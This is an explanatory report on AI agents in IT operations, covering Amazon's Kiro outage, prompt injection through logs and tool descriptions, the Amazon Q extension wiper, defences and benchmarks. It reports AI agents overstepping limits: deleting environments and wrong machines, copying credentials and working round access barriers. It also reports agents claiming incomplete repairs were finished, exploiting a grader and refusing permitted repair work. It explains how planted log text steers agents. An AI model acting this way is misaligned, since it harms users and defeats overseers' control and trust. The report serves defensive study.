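The October outage shows that software without AI can do far more damage than Kiro reportedly did, so AI is not to blame for outages in general. But it, too, leaves open whether an agent makes a small outage more likely.

An engineer was probably less likely than the agent to delete the environment, if the newspaper's sources described the decision correctly. When engineers can rebuild an environment from a written description, deleting and recreating it is often the quickest way to fix a problem, and in staging this harms nobody. An agent may have picked up the habit from the many written examples of engineers doing this. In production, though, most engineers would first ask how long the rebuild would take and who would lose the service in the meantime. They would also expect to answer for the result. But this is a judgement about engineers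 in general, and the engineer in this case may have been ready to delete the environment too.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide the question:

| Evidence | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's instructions to Kiro | Whether the agent chose deletion or somebody suggested it | Nothing |
| Kiro's approval settings and the record of its session | Whether a person accepted the deletion or never saw it | Amazon's description of the default setting |
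| The role's history | Whether engineers had long been able to delete the environment and had left it alone | That its permissions were broader than expected |
| The team's usual repair for the same fault | Whether engineers also rebuild in production | Nothing |
| Outages per thousand changes, for agents and for engineers | Whether agents cause more of them | Amazon's remark that it had seen no evidence of this |

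Amazon probably has most of this. The Decoder mentions an internal postmortem, and Amazon's post describes a regular process for reviewing such errors. But AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant customer impact, and its list has no entry for Cost Explorer. That policy is reasonable for a minor service, but it means outsiders have a detailed technical account of the outage that didn't involve AI, and only anonymous sources and a press statement for the one that did. Even the internal records might not be conclusive. A better test would be to run repeated trials in a copy of the system, as with PocketOS, but with engineers attempting the same repair for comparison.

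Amazon relies on its statement, in the second row of the table, that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. If that default was on, a person approved the deletion and the approval step did not prevent it. If somebody had turned it off, the agent acted alone because a person had changed its settings. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the second possibility better. In either case, Kiro may not have violated any instruction, whereas the agent at Replit broke a freeze.

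The access-control explanation is still correct, though incomplete. Either a narrower role or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage, so asking which was *the* cause is not very useful. It makes sense to start with the role, because Amazon can correct it in an afternoon and be sure of the result. The agent's choice is harder to correct. In October, engineers found the faulty code, changed it and checked that the race condition could not recur. No similar repair exists for an agent's preference for deletion, and the safeguards that Amazon has announced concern people and permissions.

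### Inheriting the operator's permissions

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. When an engineer starts an agent in her own session, the agent usually inherits her permissions, meaning that it sends its commands under her role.

Letting an agent inherit an engineer's permissions is convenient because nobody has to set up anything new, and the agent can never do more than the engineer could. But by the standard of least privilege, which limits access to what the present task needs, the agent nearly always has too much access, even when the engineer's own role is exactly right. Her permissions have to cover her whole job, including emergencies that come up once a year. On an ordinary day she uses very few of them, and she leaves the rest alone because she knows what they would do. An agent that she asks to fix one setting receives all of them but lacks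 her knowledge of the system. At AWS the role was too broad even for the engineer. The Stack quotes Amazon as calling this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but when agents inherit permissions, every mistake in a person's role is also a mistake in the agent's role.

An agent can also receive its operator's exemptions from review. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), an article from The Verge copied in the AI Incident Database, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made too broad. An engineer's experience may be a good reason to let her skip a review, but it isn't a reason to let the software she runs skip one.

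Inherited permissions also make it harder to find out what happened. If the server's log records only the engineer's role, it doesn't show whether she or the agent issued the delete command. Investigators then need a saved record of the agent's session. Google avoids this problem by giving agents separate identities. The Kiro team's agent for sorting faults has read-only access.

Some engineers would go further and reduce the permissions that people themselves hold, so that agents inherit fewer. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all, with or without AI. Under that rule, an agent working in an engineer's session could delete very little. But somebody must be able to act directly in an outage like October's, when the tools that normally managed the DNS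 records had stopped working.

### Peer review as the remedy

After the December outage, AWS introduced what Amazon calls "mandatory peer review for production access", along with staff training and other safeguards it did not list. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with the claim that the outage was simply user error. That criticism is a little unfair, because peer review also catches mistakes that people make without AI. In 2012 AWS responded similarly to its developer's accident by requiring approval for each access to the load balancer data.

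When AWS described the remedy in 2012, it wrote that it already used this protection across all its services but had failed to enable it properly for that data. If the Financial Times is right, engineers in 2025 could again change a production system without anyone else's approval. Amazon has not explained whether Cost Explorer was another exception or the rule had loosened over the years.

It's also unclear what the reviewer now reviews. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The phrase "production access" could mean that a colleague approves an engineer's request to enter the production environment. That colleague might notice that the role was too broad, which was the cause Amazon named. But the approval would come before the agent chose its commands, so only a review of the deletion itself could be relied on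 to catch it. Quinn describes the remedy as peer review of AI-generated production changes, which would be closer to reviewing the deletion, but Amazon did not describe it that way.

Mandatory review matters because developers often skip voluntary checks. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software, in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to be correct but only 48% always checked it before committing. Quinn objects that review takes people, and Amazon has been laying them off. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, counts about 14,000 corporate jobs cut in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. But many of those cut were managers, and nobody has shown that reviewers are in short supply.

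In March 2026 Amazon's retail site, which is separate from AWS, had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon published another correction, stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have.

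By Amazon's account, the agent in this outage only gave advice and a person decided to act on it, so tighter permissions for the agent would have made no difference. Amazon's retail division responded by slowing changes down. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports 90 days of "controlled friction" for about 335 of its most critical systems. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also denies requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Such a sign-off might have helped if the senior engineer remembered how the system had changed since the wiki page was written, but a reviewer who relied on the same wiki would probably have approved the change.

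## Commands planted by outsiders in what an agent reads

The wiki page that misled Amazon's engineer was only out of date, but outsiders can deliberately plant misleading text where an operations agent will read it. If the agent acts on that text, the outsider has achieved remote command execution without stealing a password.

### From a web request to a command

A visitor to an online shop can plant a command in the server's log by requesting a page that doesn't exist. The server logs the error with the requested address and the name of the visitor's browser. The visitor's computer supplies both, so the visitor can replace either with a sentence recommending a command. When an agent later investigates the errors, the harness copies the log into the model's input along with the engineer's request. If the model treats the sentence as advice about the fault, it may write the recommended command,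 which the harness then runs.

Rejecting semicolons, as in MITRE's example, would not help against a planted sentence, because it can look like any other note about a fault and its repair. An agent is supposed to find such notes in tickets and runbooks (written procedures for known problems).

Outsiders can write some of the text an agent reads, including file names and tool descriptions. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that whoever uploads a file to cloud storage chooses its name, and that a good provider records the name exactly. Agents also read descriptions of their tools, which often come from other companies. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes an attack in which text in a tool's description leads the agent to finish its real task and then pass the user's request and its own answer to an extra logging tool. Planted text can also outlast the task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM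 Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites.

### The first attack on operations agents

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first security analysis of AI agents for IT operations. They attacked the agents through telemetry (the logs, measurements and request records that a running system produces about itself). They assumed an attacker who could use the target's public website but had no special access and knew nothing about the agent behind it.

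The attack program first listed every place on the site that accepted input. It then sent faulty requests with the planted text in each field it could change, so that some of the errors would carry the text into the logs. The errors also set off an alert, which started the agent. In the main experiments, the alert went off after more than 100 errors within 60 seconds.

The planted text gave a false cause for the errors and a repair that would leave the system open to attack, but no instruction to abandon the task. When Pasquini and colleagues instead used ten stock prompt injections, of the kind that tell a model to ignore its instructions, none of them worked, and the agent recognised an attack in just over half of the runs.

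The targets were a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site, all demonstration applications from a test suite for operations agents. The researchers combined them with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing from an attacker's software source, returning to a program version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. Among the three applications, the rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because the attacker could insert text only into recorded web addresses, which garbled it.

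A trial counted as a success if another model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The 90% therefore measures how often the agent recommended the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. The applications also had no real fault, so the agent had no evidence of a true cause to weigh against the planted explanation. In a real outage it would have such evidence, and the attack might work less often.

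Detectors from Microsoft and Meta that screen a model's input for prompt injection missed every planted text, and a third detector caught only 15%.

### Newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 with 32 texts planted in cloud logs, error reports and build output. The agent could try to run any command, but the harness intercepted the dangerous ones. Each model received each text five times. Ten harmless logs served as a comparison.

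| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried a dangerous command after harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
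| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, but it tried dangerous commands of its own in about a fifth of the attacks and in none of the harmless cases, so the planted text probably still affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one. Part of its problem, like Llama's, is that it acts on old repair notes that nobody planted. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten harmless logs.

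An agent could also recognise an attack and still try to carry out part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted text as suspicious and removed an address that the command would have sent data to, but then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

Shah also added a sentence telling the models to report their findings without repairing anything. Every model except Llama then tried 2% or less of the planted commands, while Llama still tried 30%. The effect was large, but the same kind of instruction failed at Replit, and a team that wants an agent to repair things can't use it.

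Resistance has therefore improved since the first study, though very unevenly, and stronger models have come out since April. The tests also overstate the models' resistance in one respect, because the planted texts were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can try again with new wording. Shah cites earlier work in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past all eight defences tested.

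### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

An outsider can also put an instruction into the agent's own software. Amazon's coding tool Q Developer has an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, and anyone can propose a change to the extension's public source code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), an intruder told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change on 13 July and received administrator credentials in return. TechTarget quotes AWS's explanation that the project's build settings contained a token with the wrong scope.

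AWS (2025) explained in a security bulletin that the intruder used the token to add code to the project, and that the release process automatically included it. Version 1.84.0 came out on 17 July with an instruction to wipe data. Shah describes the instruction's targets as cloud storage, servers and user accounts.

No customer lost anything. AWS found that a syntax error had kept the injected code from running. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports that the hacker deliberately made the wiper defective and meant it as a message about security. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the instruction failed because of a flaw in the intruder's code, after passing every check that AWS had in place. AWS then replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

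Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentions speculation that a working version might have endangered a million developers. That is probably too high, because SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 covers every installation since the extension first appeared, and nobody has published how many people had version 1.84.0.

This was an attack on the supply chain, the route by which software reaches its users, and cleaning up logs would not have prevented it. The instruction came in a program that developers had good reason to trust. As at PocketOS, the weak point was a token with more permissions than its job required. A token that could not change the code would have stopped the intruder, and requiring a person to read each release might also have done so.

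### Keeping planted text from becoming a command

The most direct defence is to mark which parts of the input are data. The harness wraps each log field in labels and tells the model that nothing inside them is an instruction. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model, on records of attacks against a company's systems. When planted text claimed to come from an administrator, the labels reduced the share of attacks that the model classified as harmless from 68% to 15%. The labels helped less when the model had to write a summary, where text that imitated the end of the log succeeded 96% of the time without them and 75% of the time with them. An attacker can also imitate the labels, because they are text in the same input.

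A stronger form of separation keeps the outsider's text away from the model. The harness stores the text under a name, and the model can pass that name from one tool to another without reading the contents. This suits an agent that forwards files, but an agent diagnosing a server failure usually needs to read some of the server's log.

The harness can also restrict what the agent may do after it has read untrusted text. It labels each piece of text with its source, keeps that label attached through every later step, and refuses any risky command that depends on an untrusted source. Security engineers call this information flow control. Shah and Kathrotia cite one such system that stopped every targeted attack in a standard test, with a small loss of usefulness.

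Operations work makes this harder, because the agent reads logs from the beginning. If the harness condenses a long session into one summary and gives that summary the lowest trust level of anything in the session, a single log line makes the whole summary untrusted, including the engineer's request. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately. The trust labels must also come from the harness. In one study they cite, a single planted line that imitated a source label defeated a simple check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Labels also get lost when agents merge old notes in their memory. In 48 of 49 tested combinations of model and memory system, the merged notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use.

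Sanitising telemetry means removing the outsider's words before the model sees them. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter, AIOpsShield, that does this. Before deployment, the defender runs the attack program against the application with a harmless marker in place of the planted text, then searches all telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where it appears. The filter then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral names such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same name, so the agent can still notice that one user failed to log in forty times.

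With the filter on, none of the attacks succeeded. The filter barely affected the agent's ordinary work, as it solved 17 of 36 troubleshooting runs with the filter and 18 without. But those runs covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, neither of which depends on what visitors typed. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashed the checkout page, the filter would hide the cause from the agent, although engineers could still read the original log. The filter also misses any field the defender failed to find, and it does not cover other routes, such as a malicious tool.

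*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes changing what programs record. Its system writes short records with fixed fields, for example that a payment service went from ready to degraded and that one of its three copies is running. Free text is stored separately, and the record only refers to it. The paper reports no successful injection in 50 attempts per configuration. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since an attack that works 5% of the time would still fail all 50 times in about one in thirteen tests. The system also signs its records to show that nobody altered them later, but a signature can't show that a record was true when a compromised server wrote it.

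The defences described so far try to protect the model's judgement. Engineers can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and give it only the permissions its task needs. In the simplest case, an agent that only investigates gets read-only tools. It can still give bad advice, but it can't act on it. Engineers can limit the damage further by isolating the agent's network and keeping credentials out of its reach.

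*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for agents that must make changes. Before a configuration change runs, the gate looks up the approval record in a separate system and checks that the record covers this tool, device and exact change, and that the maintenance window is open. A planted note claiming that a manager has approved the change has no effect, because the gate ignores what the agent has read.

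Without any defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Warnings and labels in the prompt reduced this to between 18% and 26%, and a second model that checked each choice reduced it to 10%. Banning configuration changes reduced it to 5% but also blocked all the legitimate ones. The gate, which relies on approval records, blocked every attack and allowed every approved change. The study used three small open models and only ten approved changes, so its rates may not carry over to larger models. The gate's result should carry over better because it doesn't depend on the model, but the gate is useless if an attacker can edit the approval records.

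It is the most convincing of these defences for planned work. During an outage, however, there is usually no approved change on file, because nobody knew in advance what would break, so somebody has to approve the repair on the spot.

### What a human approver can see

Shah recommends that a person confirm every command that modifies infrastructure, which would help against the cruder attacks. For example, an engineer who knows where the company gets its software may well refuse to install from an unfamiliar source, however good the agent's reasons sound.

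The approver often relies on the agent's report, which the planted text has already shaped. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed their false repairs to look like common, valid ones. The agents also made the false story more convincing without any help from the attacker. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it in its diagnosis. The version was correct, so a reviewer who checked it would have gained confidence in a false explanation. The researchers did not test the reports on people, so it is unknown how many engineers would have approved them.

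Omissions are even harder to catch because they give a reviewer nothing to question. When attacks succeeded, the summaries that Pandey and Bhujang collected usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely stated explicitly that an event was harmless.

Sometimes the approver can't see the command properly or never gets the chance to refuse it. AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) concerns commands that could run without a person's confirmation after the agent opened a malicious file, and invisible characters that could obscure those commands. Another AWS bulletin, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes a flaw that let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project. That approval covered the whole folder and came before the user had seen any of the commands.

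An approver adds most when they can see evidence that the agent did not select, starting with the original log. A false repair may look reasonable in a summary, but in the log it appears where a username or browser name should be, and repair advice has no legitimate reason to be there. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields behind any conclusion that an event is harmless, which would show the reviewer which line to check.

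Reading the log is not enough if the attacker has also produced real symptoms, such as the flood of errors in the first study, which would show up on every graph. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking whether a single source accounts for most of the bad results. In the flood, an engineer could ask whether ordinary customers were getting errors at all. If they weren't, the right response was to block the sender and leave the server alone. An approver who is asked only whether the repair fits the diagnosis would probably not think to check where the errors came from.

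## How well agents diagnose and repair live systems

An agent can also mishandle an ordinary fault, with no attacker involved. To measure how often this happens, researchers set up a working application, break it on purpose and let an agent try to repair it. They call a set of such tasks with fixed scoring rules a benchmark. The best agents of 2026 repair between 64% and 79% of isolated incidents, depending on the benchmark. In one test with many overlapping faults, the agents repaired almost none of them in time.

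### How a benchmark breaks a system

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 problems on Kubernetes, software that runs an application across many machines and restarts the parts that crash. One problem uses a small social network:

1. The benchmark starts the network and sends it a steady stream of artificial user requests.
2. A program gives the service that handles user accounts a wrong port number, so other services can no longer reach it.
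3. The agent reads measurements, logs and records of individual requests. It can also run commands that change the system.
4. The agent submits a written diagnosis. Another model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about the component, the details of the fault and the extent of the damage. At least seven answers must be yes.
5. The agent repairs the system. A program then checks that the fault is gone and that user requests succeed again.

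The diagnosis and the repair get separate scores because an agent can succeed at one and fail at the other. Depending on the agent and model, the agents repaired the system in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. When they succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis, sometimes they had applied the usual remedy for a symptom without understanding its cause, and sometimes they had kept trying until something worked. One agent, Stratus, averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts on a test system don't affect users, but in production each one changes something people are using.

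An agent that receives a repair task already knows that something is wrong, so testing detection needs a different set-up. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no notice of a fault. Every two minutes, the agent receives the growing list of alerts and must decide whether there is an incident and which alerts belong to it. It gets credit for detection if it groups at least one of a fault's alerts into the right incident, then for naming the cause, then for the repair.

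Some benchmarks also score the evidence behind a diagnosis, since a model can name the right cause by luck. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) contains 503 recorded failures from two demonstration shops. In one failure, the payment service returns errors, which make the checkout service fail, so customers can't place orders. To get full marks, an agent has to name the payment service and the type of fault, trace how the failure spread, and cite the error counts at each step. More than 6,000 teams have entered competitions that used the paper's cases and scoring rules, but the paper doesn't rank named models.

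Cai and colleagues dropped many of the faults they caused, either because the system absorbed them by itself or because they left too little trace for an expert to follow. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes some of the faults that would most puzzle an engineer on call. Most of the failures in the study have a single clean cause, and its shops have about a dozen services each, whereas a production system can have thousands.

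### The benchmarks of 2025

OpenRCA, published in 2025, contains 335 recorded failures from three companies' systems, and agents have to identify only when, where and why each one happened. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, from the same year, agents can also repair a live test system. Clark and colleagues copied 34 problems from those two benchmarks into their own and found them fairly easy for strong models. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, repaired 83% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

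Scores on the original versions can be misleading. ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, and Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. In both older benchmarks, the program that causes the fault also runs where the agent can find it and switch it off.

Agents did much worse on 13 problems of new kinds. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the copied problems but only 28% of the new ones. In one new problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. In another, a brief overload made every request time out and retry at once, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the original cause had passed. The agents could find either the retry settings or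 the shortage of capacity, but none identified both.

Every combination of agent and model also became worse at diagnosis when the benchmark briefly disrupted parts of the system unrelated to the fault. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, which is a problem in production because unrelated anomalies are nearly always present. Some later found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it.

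### Results from autumn 2026

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under stricter rules. Its 20 tasks use a shop system, a business management system and a workplace chat system. The agent has an hour and narrow permissions. After it finishes, user traffic continues for three minutes while a program measures errors and delays. The program also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact. A repair must pass all of these checks.

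| Benchmark | Task | Best performer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym (Clark and colleagues) | Diagnose | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% |
| SREGym | Repair | Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% |
| SREGym | Both in the same run | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% |
| Incident-Arena (Fu and colleagues) | Repair safely and lastingly | GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon (Tian and colleagues) | Repair overlapping faults in time | A rule-based program with no language model | 2.4% |

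The SREGym rows cover runs without added disturbances. Stronger models have come out since that study. GPT-6 Astra reached 64.3% at its second-highest reasoning setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% of trials, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 44% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 came last with 26% each. Each task had three trials per setting, so the gap between the top two could be due to chance.

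The SRE-Marathon figure looks far worse because the test is far harder. About 60 faults arrive within an hour, roughly six are active at any moment, and each disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, so a slow repair gets no credit. Tian and colleagues chose this pace to stress the agents and don't present it as a typical hour. They also used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty service, then tried two settings that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's rules rejected. It got to the correct rollback about two minutes before the fault disappeared, which was too late.

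The overall SRE-Marathon score also gives credit for detection and diagnosis. An agent that used fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose them scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. The rule-based program with no language model came second with 33.5. Freedom to explore lowered agents' scores under this load, at least with these models.

Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. One method led to 50% more failed or slow traffic than a run where nothing acted on the faults. Small differences on this measure are probably noise, since a method with no recorded interventions did 1% to 7% better than doing nothing, but noise would not easily explain a 50% difference.

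In DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. The gap may be smaller for newer models or other kinds of work.

### Correct repairs that still failed

Incident-Arena had a reference solution for each task. Agents took the solution's first step after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials (41%) still failed.

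In 340 of these trials, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent stopped while a queue was still draining or a service was restarting. More often, it fixed the fault but didn't clean up the resulting damage, such as duplicated records. Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things that already worked. In 38 trials, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised the limit too far.

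Agents that left the system alone after completing the repair passed 70% of the time, while those that made further changes passed 53%. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the average cost. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 trials and declared it complete in 549 of those, so engineers have reason to doubt an agent's statement that it has finished.

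Model providers' safeguards against hacking sometimes made a model refuse the repair work. Retrying usually solved this, but a team that relies on an agent at night needs to know that it may refuse.

### How a harmful repair can pass

Suppose an agent finds that the checkout service can't read a database table, and gives the service full access to the whole database. Orders go through again and errors fall to zero, so a test that measures only orders and errors records a success. But the service now has permissions it doesn't need, and nobody will notice until someone misuses them. An agent could also empty a blocked queue, which restores speed but discards whatever customers had sent.

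Fu and colleagues designed their safety checks to catch shortcuts like these, but such checks can protect only what their designers thought of. In an earlier version of one task, an agent found a flaw in the test environment and gained the ability to run commands remotely on the grading component.

A test system also lacks most of the operational context that makes a production repair risky. An agent that restarts the checkout service during a simulated outage gets the same score even if the restart would have been a disaster on the day of a sale. Benchmark scores therefore mainly measure technical skill on faults that are suitable for testing, and are much weaker evidence of whether an agent would choose a good moment for a repair or recognise that it should leave something alone.

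### Developers' tests of data destruction

AI developers test whether their models destroy data and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes tasks in which the model has to finish its work without overwriting a user's changes and data, which testers have placed in the way.

| Model | Left the user's data intact | Also completed the task correctly |
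|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, overwrote something in about one task in six. The testers designed these tasks to cause accidents, so the rate in everyday work should be much lower. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious but relied on training for GPT-5.6, which may explain some of the decline from GPT-5.5.

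The same card includes a case from OpenAI's own staff. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. The approval covered specific machines but did not restrict the agent to them. A gate that compared each command with the approved names would have blocked the commands on all three machines.

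In another case, when a job couldn't read its files, the model searched hidden folders for credentials and copied them to another machine. The PocketOS agent searched for a token in much the same way. OpenAI writes that such behaviour was rare, though more frequent than with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 2.9% of cases. The test used realistic office software, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items. When both models received a written policy on when to ask the user first, neither took a destructive action. So written instructions do reduce accidents, even though they failed at Replit. The policy did not help with service disruptions, which occurred in 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases and 0.3% of GPT-6 Astra's with the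 policy in place.

Astra's zero failures in office software don't establish that it would never delete a production database, and OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't prove reliability elsewhere. Another test in the card is more relevant to operations because it measures whether the model respects a barrier, such as an "AccessDenied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test ran without OpenAI's other safeguards, but the deletion at PocketOS began with the same behaviour.

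### The Kiro team's triage agent

Teams can still use an agent despite these weaknesses by letting it investigate and leaving the repair to people. Amazon's Kiro team does this with its own product, the agent that the Financial Times linked to the Cost Explorer outage. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the system on the product's website. This is the vendor's own account, and no outsider has confirmed its figures.

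Triage means deciding whether an alarm is real, what has broken and who is affected. In one case, an agent helped triage an alarm for a team that runs a service passing users' requests to AI models. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the alarm reported that answers from one model were stopping halfway. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a program started an agent session. The agent measured the problem, classified it, tested competing explanations and posted its findings with links to the queries behind them. This took 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call then read the findings and decided what to do.

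In Somarouthu's account, the agent's diagnosis left two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity, and the engineer had to decide whether to fix the bug or escalate the problem. The agent had narrowed the possibilities quickly, at an hour when people think slowly, but the decision that required judgement was still the engineer's. A single case can't show how often the agent narrows the possibilities correctly. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections by engineers compared with thousands of completed runs, but a correction may concern only a detail, and the count leaves out errors that engineers didn't notice.

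The agent connects to AWS through read-only accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. The accounts are the real safeguard, because at that rate an agent that makes 100 calls in an investigation still writes something in about three of them, and at PocketOS a single call deleted the database. Some writes are harmless and necessary, such as posting the diagnosis on the ticket. But the agent also has tools for code review, the chat service Slack and the pipelines that release software, and a write to a release pipeline could change production without touching an AWS account directly.

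Much of the agent's operational context comes from 107 playbooks, each a text file on how to investigate one kind of situation. The agent starts with only an index and opens the full playbook that matches the ticket, because loading all of them would fill the model's input with advice about unrelated alarms. Engineers review the playbooks the way they review code. For a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a playbook or an addition to an existing one, and people check the draft.

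Playbooks are good at passing on what an experienced engineer would check first. In an earlier incident, the agent matched each error to the part of the service that had handled it and found that 96.5% came from two isolated sections, although the fault had seemed to affect a whole model. The team's playbook for rate limits gained a similar section-by-section check on the same night as the incident that prompted it, so people and agents can start there when they investigate the next such alarm.

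A playbook contains only what somebody wrote down about a kind of incident, so it lacks the details of the current one. It can include an instruction to check for recent deployments, but it won't include a migration that a colleague mentioned at lunch or a customer's important launch in the morning. If the index leads to the wrong playbook, the agent will investigate the wrong problem. Playbooks also go out of date, as did the wiki page that misled the engineer in Amazon's retail division. The Kiro team had similar trouble with its system for storing lessons, which at one point accepted whatever text was waiting. A bad lesson is worse than a bad diagnosis because the system passes it to every later session.

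### Counting incidents

Benchmarks provide error rates for artificial faults. For real faults, the public mostly has lists of incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data and AI security products, so it benefits when companies worry about such cases. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also keeps a log of AI incidents.

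Neither kind of list can show how reliable agents are, because calculating an error rate requires the number of attempts, which nobody has published. If the 188 cases came from a million tasks, agents caused damage about once in 5,300 tasks, compared with once in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. A company might reasonably ban agents from production at the first rate and have little concern about them at the second.

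The count of failures is also incomplete. Companies have little reason to publicise accidents that customers didn't notice, while angry posts that quote a chatbot admitting its mistake spread quickly. A rising count could mean that agents are getting worse, that more people are using them or that more people are reporting failures.

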